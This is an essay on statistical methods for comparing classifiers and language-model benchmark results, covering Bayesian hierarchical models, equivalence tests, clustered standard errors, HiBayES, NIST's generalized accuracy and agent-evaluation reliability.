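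The results for hidden naive Bayes and j48 show the effect of the different thresholds. The ordinary signed-rank test gives a non-significant p-value of 0.067. The Bayesian version gives hidden naive Bayes a probability of 0.97, above the 0.95 threshold, even though it tests for a larger difference using the same averages. A one-sided probability of 0.97 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, so the strength of the evidence is nearly the same in both versions.

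### Do the variances explain aode against j48?

The comparison of aode with j48 comes closest to showing the effect of the variances. Both Bayesian methods use the same datasets, region and threshold, but only the hierarchical model uses the results of individual folds. Under the hierarchical model, the probability that aode is practically better falls from 0.91 to 0.46, and the probability of equivalence rises from 0.03 to 0.51. The result for aode and j48gr is similar, but it adds little evidence because j48 and j48gr are almost the same algorithm.

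Benavoli and colleagues attribute the change to the variances. They take a substantial disagreement between the two tests to mean that the cross-validation estimates are highly variable. This could happen. Suppose that the averages have a mean of 0.8 points and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and that the true differences are normally distributed. If a researcher treats all the scatter as real, the first algorithm is practically better on 47% of new datasets, and 30% of the differences lie inside the region. If three-quarters of the variance is measurement error, σ_0 is only 1.25 points. The first algorithm is then practically better on 44% of new datasets and 49% of the differences lie inside the region, so equivalence becomes the most probable outcome even though the averages are the same.

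The hierarchical model also forecasts the accuracy difference on a single new dataset, while the Bayesian signed-rank test examines the mean difference across two. These inferences can give very different answers, as Benavoli and colleagues' own averages for naive Bayes and aode show, although they call the inferences formally equivalent. The average difference is within one point on 27 of the 54 datasets, while aode leads by more than that on 24 and naive Bayes on three. Equivalence is therefore the most common outcome for single datasets. For pairs of datasets, however, aode leads by more than one point in 58% of cases and only 39% are within one point, because a few large wins for aode raise the mean of many pairs.

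Counting single datasets instead of pairs can change the verdict. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a Bayesian sign test, which counts single datasets but uses the same averages, region and prior as the signed-rank test, which counts pairs. Neither test uses the variances. For naive Bayes and aode, the sign test's formula gives equivalence a probability of about 0.69 and aode 0.31, while the signed-rank test gives aode 0.90. This difference of 0.59 in aode's probability is larger than the 0.45 between the hierarchical model and the two-step test for aode and j48.

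The variances may explain the result for aode and j48, but the published figures do not show that they do. The hierarchical model also assumes a Student distribution, which the Bayesian signed-rank test does not. A researcher could settle the question by fitting the hierarchical model to the same results twice, once with a separate variance for each dataset and once with a common variance. Corani, Benavoli and their colleagues do not report this comparison.

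The ordinary signed-rank test finds no significant difference between aode and j48 (p = 0.077), and the hierarchical model gives no verdict either, so even here the standard procedure would not have misled anyone. Only the Bayesian test that uses averages comes close to a verdict that aode is better.

Later applications do not isolate the variances either. *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* compares several analyses of the same results, from 96 models that were tested on 48 course sessions to predict which students would drop out of an online course. With the Friedman and Nemenyi tests, the top group had 19 models, the best one and 18 that the tests could not separate from it. With the hierarchical model, the top group had only four.

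The 19 models are those that the Nemenyi test did not show to be worse than the best model, while the four are those that the hierarchical model showed to be equivalent to it. The two counts would be comparable only if the second also included any models for which the hierarchical model's result was inconclusive.

The Nemenyi test also corrects for all 4,560 possible pairs, so two models had to differ by at least 22.6 in mean rank to count as significantly different. It therefore found no significant difference between the best model, with an average AUC of 0.90, and several models with averages below 0.80. The hierarchical analysis made no such correction. The two methods also differ in their null hypotheses, in whether they use ranks and in whether they use fold results, but the correction alone may account for much of the difference in their verdicts.

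### Significance tests for equivalence

Corani and colleagues write that null-hypothesis tests cannot recognise equivalent classifiers. They consider running the signed-rank test twice, with null hypotheses of +1 and −1 point, but dismiss the idea because failing to reject both hypotheses would prove nothing. That is true, but in an equivalence test the evidence for equivalence comes from rejecting both hypotheses in favour of a difference between −1 and +1 point.

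In the standard procedure, called two one-sided tests, the researcher first tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is −1 point or lower, and then the hypothesis that it is +1 point or higher. If she rejects both, she concludes that the difference lies between −1 and +1 point. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that rejecting both at the 0.05 level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside that range. The procedure has been standard since the 1980s in drug testing, where manufacturers use it to show that a generic drug matches the original.

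*Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) presents equivalence tests and the Bayesian region as ways to show that a difference is irrelevant. Wainer (2022) notes in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* that they remain uncommon in computing.

On a single dataset, the two approaches give nearly the same verdicts. The posterior probability that the true difference is below −1 point equals the p-value of the first one-sided test, and the posterior probability that it is above 1 point equals the p-value of the second. The Bayesian rule requires these two probabilities to sum to less than 0.05, while the equivalence test requires only that each be below 0.05. The equivalence test would therefore confirm all 80 findings of equivalence in the table of 540 comparisons, and perhaps add a few.

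Across datasets, a researcher can add one point to every average difference and run a one-sided signed-rank test, then repeat the test after subtracting one point instead. The differences between j48 and j48gr are mostly well inside the region, so this would almost certainly show equivalence. She could also use a random-effects meta-analysis, which keeps the variances, and check whether the confidence interval for δ_0 lies inside the region. Either test would establish that the typical or average difference is small. The Bayesian model also estimates how often the difference will be small on new datasets.

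Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. Knopov and Shvai examined an experiment in which two training methods differed by less than 0.006 in average AUC after two training runs each. With a margin of 0.01, the equivalence test gave p = 0.33. They calculated that an experiment of this size had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and that an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the two methods were exactly equal. The required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many runs.

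If the average accuracy differences between two classifiers have a standard deviation of 3.3 points across datasets, as they do for naive Bayes and AODE, a researcher would need about 93 datasets for an 80% chance of showing that the mean difference is within one point, even if it were exactly zero. If she has only 20, failing to show equivalence is very weak evidence that the mean difference is larger than one point.

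### How wide should the region be?

The width of one percentage point has little justification. Benavoli and colleagues call it reasonable for classification, and Corani and colleagues call it a sensible default that others may change. Wainer objects that they do not justify the number, but adds that it is close to a threshold he had proposed from other evidence, and twice as large as a later one.

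Wainer also shares Demšar's objection that a one-point gain matters more on some datasets than on others. He knew of no proposed region for other measures, such as the AUC. The study of online courses simply used 0.01 for the AUC as well.

Wainer suggests defining the region by the probability that one algorithm beats another on a dataset, which would work for any performance measure. His method counts wins, so it does not use the size of the differences directly. He also proposes a "local" region, which treats the result on a dataset as a tie if the difference is small compared with the noise there. This brings the within-dataset spread back into the comparison, but it judges the importance of a difference by its size relative to the noise. A gain of half a point could count as a win on a dataset where results vary very little, while a gain of several points might count as a tie where they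 vary a lot.

The study comparing part-of-speech taggers also based its region on noise, matching the width to a 95% confidence interval. This gave 0.2 points for accuracy on single words, and two to three points for accuracy on whole sentences and on words not in the training data. A larger test set would have given a narrower region, although the practical value of a correct label does not depend on the size of the test set. For future work, the study recommends basing the region on how much human annotators disagree, or on the error rate that begins to harm a later task.

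Even with a fixed region, the verdict can depend on the decision rule. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues compared two question-answering systems on 2,376 questions, with accuracies of 72.4% and 68.9%. The 95% posterior interval for the difference ran from 0.94 to 6.12 points. Because this interval slightly overlapped the region within one point of zero, they concluded that the experiment could not support a practical difference. But they put the probability that the difference was inside the region at only 0.027, so under the rule of Benavoli and colleagues, the first system would have counted as practically better.

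A researcher can try several widths to see how much the choice matters, as Corani and colleagues did for j48 and j48gr. It matters a great deal for naive Bayes and aode. The table counts the 54 average differences under three widths, without correcting for noise, and treats differences exactly on the boundary as equivalent.

| Region, in points | aode practically better | Practically equivalent | naive Bayes practically better |
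|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to +0.5 | 33 | 17 | 4 |
| −1 to +1 | 24 | 27 | 3 |
| −2 to +2 | 16 | 37 | 1 |

With a region of half a point either way, aode is practically better on most of the datasets, while with two points the classifiers are equivalent on most of them. With the original one point, the two outcomes are almost equally common.

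## The same averaging in language model benchmarks

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers usually report a model's average score on each benchmark, and often average those scores into one overall figure. As with classifiers, each average leaves out how much the individual results vary.

Cross-validation trains new classifiers for every fold, but a benchmark tests one finished model, so no training sets overlap. Questions take the place of folds, and benchmarks or subject areas take the place of datasets. Repeated answers to the same question often form another level below the questions, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and its answers can differ. Results are correlated if several questions concern the same text, if all questions share a prompt, or if the model attempts a question repeatedly.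 Researchers can estimate most of this correlation from the data, but they cannot estimate the fold correlation ρ that way.

### Repeated answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to report a standard error with every benchmark score, at a time when most of them simply printed the highest score in bold. He treats a benchmark's n questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The score on question i is a_i + e_i, where a_i is the model's average score over endless attempts at that question and e_i is the noise in one answer. The variance of the benchmark average is then

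[variance of a_i + average variance of e_i] / n

Averaging K answers to each question divides the variance within questions by K but doesn't change the variance between questions. In Miller's example, answers are either right or wrong and the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. Averaging two answers per question reduces the total variance by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Repeating cross-validation has a similar limit.

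Because a_i takes a new value for every question, a benchmark with 500 questions provides 500 values of it, whereas a single dataset provides only one value of the error shared by its folds. The researcher can therefore compare the spread between questions with the spread among answers to the same question. In Miller's example, two answers to the same question have a correlation of 1/3, so ten answers provide as much information as 2.5 independent ones. An error that affects the whole benchmark, such as one caused by a prompt that happens to suit one model, still takes only one value, so she has to vary the prompt to measure its effect.

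Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, does not remove the limit. In a true-or-false version of the example, a temperature of zero eliminates the randomness in the answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as with one answer per question at the original temperature, and sampling more answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

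### Related questions

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for these. For every pair of questions in the same group, it adds the product of their deviations from the average score. If the model tends to get all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic's models on two reading benchmarks, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages. The standard errors in the table are in points out of 100.

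| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error if independent | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

Errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40–60% too small.

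Some benchmarks have related questions but no labels showing which belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts automatically by the similarity of their text. They tested two small models, Mamba and Pythia, on four sets of attack prompts and found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping also changed the averages, because their method gives every group the same weight regardless of size. For one set of attacks, the plain success rates were 0.31 against Mamba and 0.21 against Pythia, while one version of the grouping gave 0.26 and 0.24.

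The interval for Mamba narrowed from 0.22–0.40 to 0.24–0.28, even though the prompts now counted as fewer independent observations. The wider interval allows for other prompts the benchmark could have contained, while the narrower one covers only the groups in it.

### These questions or similar ones

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which is based on this distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the questions that could have been in that set. For classifiers, the corresponding distinction is between the average over a given collection of datasets and the average over the population those datasets come from.

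Two extreme cases show why the distinction matters. Suppose a model scores 83% on 100 questions. It might always get the same 83 right and the other 17 wrong, or it might have an 83% chance of getting each question right. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points.

| Target | Answers per question | Same 83 always right | 83% chance on each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1 | 0 | 3.8 |
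| Benchmark accuracy | 10 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Generalized accuracy | 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Generalized accuracy | 10 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

If the model answers each question once, the usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, gives 3.8 points in both cases. This is correct for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy whenever questions differ in difficulty.

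Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (exam-style questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, confirms that the simple average gives valid but unnecessarily wide intervals for generalized accuracy. Collecting more answers per question narrows the intervals, and using a mixed model narrows them further. For some pairs of models, the difference in benchmark accuracy was significant but the difference in generalized accuracy was not.

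The mixed model gives each question a difficulty and estimates how consistently the language models answer it. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Results varied more from question to question on the penguin task than on the fallacy task, but repeated answers to the same question were more consistent. For a more precise estimate of generalized accuracy, repeated answers would therefore help more on the fallacy task and new questions would help more on the penguin task, a difference the two averages alone would not reveal.

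### HiBayES and the objection to averaging first

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes its own framework for this kind of analysis in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The researchers argue that averaging before a significance test removes the variation between repeated answers and makes overconfident conclusions more likely. They add that averages are more precise for heavily sampled benchmarks than for lightly sampled ones, which conflicts with the t-test's assumption of equal variances.

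The first point is too strong because, as with classifiers, a standard error calculated from the scatter between question averages already includes the answer noise. This is why the simple average gives valid intervals in NIST's analysis. Researchers will be overconfident if they treat repeated answers or related questions as independent. The second point is the familiar one about unequal sampling variances.

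HiBayES replaces the separate tests with a nested Bayesian model. It describes the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), at several levels:

- Each language model has an overall level of performance.
- Its level in a domain, such as coding, is the overall level plus a deviation.
- Its level on a benchmark within that domain is the domain level plus another deviation.

The typical size of the deviations at each level is estimated along with the other parameters, so the estimates for benchmarks with few questions shrink towards the rest. The only data needed for each benchmark are the number of questions and the number of correct answers, which give the average and, if the questions are independent, v_i.

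Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the method on two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. A conventional t-test gave t = 27.30 for the difference between the two domains. The hierarchical model estimated success rates of 0.47 and 0.84, with intervals that did not overlap.

They criticise the t-test because it needs two lists of equal length, so the researcher must pad one list or discard data from the other. A paired test does have this requirement, but coding and reasoning questions do not form pairs. An ordinary test for two independent proportions uses all the answers and gives a ratio of about 25.

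In the second example, both models answered questions from four benchmarks. T-tests favoured GPT-4o on DS-1000, a benchmark of data science problems (t = 6.02), and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (t = 5.18). The hierarchical model led to the same conclusions. The next table compares the hierarchical model's intervals with ordinary ones, which extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. For DS-1000 and BoolQ, the average is taken as the midpoint of the published interval.

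| Model and questions | Number of questions | Hierarchical model, 95% interval | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coding | 1,257 | 0.44–0.49 | 0.44–0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning | 6,768 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DS-1000 | 1,000 | 0.34–0.40 | 0.34–0.40 |
| GPT-4o, DS-1000 | 1,000 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.47–0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.75–0.78 |
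| GPT-4o, BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.80–0.83 |

The intervals are practically identical, as expected with so many questions. Luettgau and colleagues write that the conventional standard errors are much narrower than their model's intervals and could mislead readers, but they are comparing one standard error with a 95% interval.

The case for the hierarchical model is stronger for overall performance. Pooling all 8,025 answers gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a success rate of about 0.78, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts the overall figure halfway between the two domains, but averaging within each domain and then across the two would also put it there.

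The model's uncertainty estimates for other domains depend heavily on its prior. The prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, while the coding and reasoning scores are 1.8 apart. Thousands of questions outweigh this prior in estimating the two domain scores. But two domains provide very little information about how much domains vary in general, which is the problem Gelman described for small numbers of groups.

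Luettgau and colleagues' rule for equivalence is also questionable. They call two models equivalent if one model's interval lies inside the other's. A model tested on only a few questions has a wide interval, which could easily contain the narrow interval of a model that is considerably better or worse. A region of practical equivalence avoids this problem because a noisy estimate of the difference will not fit inside it.

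Both examples use only the first answer to each question, so they do not test the objection to averaging repeated answers. The third example includes repeated attempts by four models at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools. Two of the models ran at several levels of reasoning effort, and each model made about ten attempts per task at each setting, for a total of 11,650 attempts. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.9, ten attempts would provide only as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

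An ordinary binomial model fitted these all-or-nothing results poorly, so Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, which allows success rates to vary more widely. Their analysis indicated that more reasoning effort helped the language model o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hardest tasks. They compared the beta-binomial model with other Bayesian models but not with a conventional test, so none of the three examples shows that averaging within questions or benchmarks leads to a wrong conclusion.

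### From one benchmark to several

Miller gives an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, in which Dreadnought scores higher on two of three benchmarks but only Galleon's lead on the third is statistically significant. Galleon is 2.5 points better on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with a standard error of 0.7. Dreadnought is 3.1 points better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with only 164 questions, with a standard error of 2.1, and 2.7 points better on MGSM, with a standard error of 1.7.

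The methods for classifiers can be applied directly to these numbers:

| Method | Galleon minus Dreadnought | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the three differences, standard error from their scatter | −1.1 | 1.8 |
| Weighted mean, σ_0 assumed to be zero | +1.3 | 0.6 |
| Random-effects meta-analysis, σ_0 estimated | −0.8 | 2.1 |

The second row is weaker evidence for Galleon than it looks, because the heterogeneity statistic Q is 12.9, when measurement error alone would give about 2. The true differences evidently vary between benchmarks, with an estimated σ_0 of 3.4 points. Accounting for this variation makes the weights nearly equal and leaves no clear winner. The standard errors are still useful, since they show that the disagreement between the benchmarks is probably real.

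A mixed model with no term for this kind of disagreement can hide it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six small language models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its mixed model has an effect for each language model, subject and question. Without the question effect, the standard error of a difference between two language models was 1.57 points. Including it reduced the standard error to 1.30, because the language models tend to get the same questions wrong.

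But his model, like the basic one Geburek and colleagues proposed, has no term for one language model being relatively better in some subjects than in others. This matters little for a claim about these 14 subjects, but the standard error would be too small for a claim about new ones.

Averages across benchmarks also depend on which benchmarks are included. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected published scores on 148 benchmarks and listed some of them more than once. The duplicates shifted models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking when all benchmarks had equal weight, and by 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions had less weight. The new weights hardly changed how well the ranking predicted results on other benchmarks, so the evidence supports them mainly as protection against duplicates.

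### Agents, tasks and scaffolds

Benchmarks for agents add another source of variation. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 attempts from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They separated the variation with a Bayesian mixed model and calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks the models:

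reliability = σ_M² / [σ_M² + σ_MT²/n_T + σ_MS²/n_S + σ_e²/(n_T n_S)]

Here σ_M² is the variance of the lasting differences between models. The variance σ_MT² arises because some models are better suited to certain tasks, and σ_MS² because some are better suited to certain scaffolds. The remaining variation is σ_e². The number of tasks is n_T, and the number of scaffolds is n_S. Reliability is 1 if only the lasting differences affect the ranking.

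More tasks reduce the terms that contain n_T but do nothing to the scaffold term. When the ranking covers several benchmarks, there is another term for models that suit particular benchmarks:

| Source of uncertainty about a model's rank | Data that reduce it |
|---|---|
| Some models suit certain tasks | More tasks |
| Some models suit certain scaffolds | More scaffolds |
| Some models suit certain benchmarks | More benchmarks |

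On the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking combinations of a model and a scaffold. Both ranges come from the same scores, but a good match between model and scaffold counts as error when ranking models and as part of the result when ranking combinations. The rankings are therefore much more reliable for choosing a complete system than for judging which underlying model is better.

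Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. By the formula, using ten scaffolds instead of two would raise that 0.153 limit to about 0.47, although an estimate based on two scaffolds is very uncertain.

Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

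They also checked their estimates of model ability against four outside benchmarks. Their rankings agreed with the outside ones at 0.79 on average, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, compared with 0.46 for a simple mean of the benchmark scores. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each comparison involved only six to 20 models and every interval for the improvement included zero. Only nine of the 54 models had been run on every benchmark, so a model's simple mean also depends on which benchmarks it was run on. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from correcting for this.

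### The case for simpler methods

Every mixed model adds assumptions, usually including one about how question difficulties are distributed. NIST acknowledges this drawback but notes that researchers can check some of the assumptions, and that doing so may expose problems with a benchmark. The checks can also fail. Mandujano Reyes simulated questions in related groups and found that a mixed model could estimate the variance between groups as zero, giving no sign that the questions were related. He instead used Miller's clustered standard error, which doesn't require a mixed model.

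Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on a normal approximation work for benchmarks with thousands of questions but are inadequate for small, specialised ones. This doesn't show that the alternative should be Bayesian, because other frequentist intervals exist.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python program that chooses among such methods automatically. Arawjo grants that Bayesian methods can be more principled in small studies, and that people tend to read confidence intervals as Bayesian probabilities anyway. He mostly stays with frequentist methods because users find it hard to construct priors, some of the Bayesian intervals he tested were too wide, many Bayesian methods need much more computation, and parts of his audience expect p-values. He still recommends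 one Bayesian interval because it performed well in his simulations.

To compare two models on numeric scores, the program by default applies the signed-rank test to the differences on individual questions. Arawjo tested the program's choices in 717,600 simulated analyses with 15 to 1,000 questions and found that error rates stayed close to their intended levels. Bootstrap intervals, which researchers calculate by repeatedly resampling their data, were usually too narrow with fewer than 100 questions.

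A method that avoids false claims can still miss real differences when there is little data. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting customer support messages. With 20 messages, choosing the prompt with the highest average meant choosing a suboptimal one 43% of the time. His program avoided false claims, but it could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples. With 80 messages, it could rule out that prompt in 97% of samples.

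More questions would not correct an error that affects all the scores. In another of Arawjo's examples, with simulated data, a language model that favoured longer texts graded 60 pieces of writing feedback in each of two versions. The plainer version was 1.5 points better, but the model's grades made it appear 0.08 points worse. Comparing the grades with human ones for 15 texts per version gave a corrected estimate of 1.43 points. Repeated measurements cannot reveal the grader's bias, just as they cannot reveal the shared error in cross-validation, but here a researcher can measure the bias by collecting human grades.

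Like Luettgau and colleagues, Arawjo warns that averaging over repeated runs hides disagreement on individual questions, so evalstats reports that variation alongside the averages. evalstats also includes intervals for repeated runs, but he has left validating them to future work.
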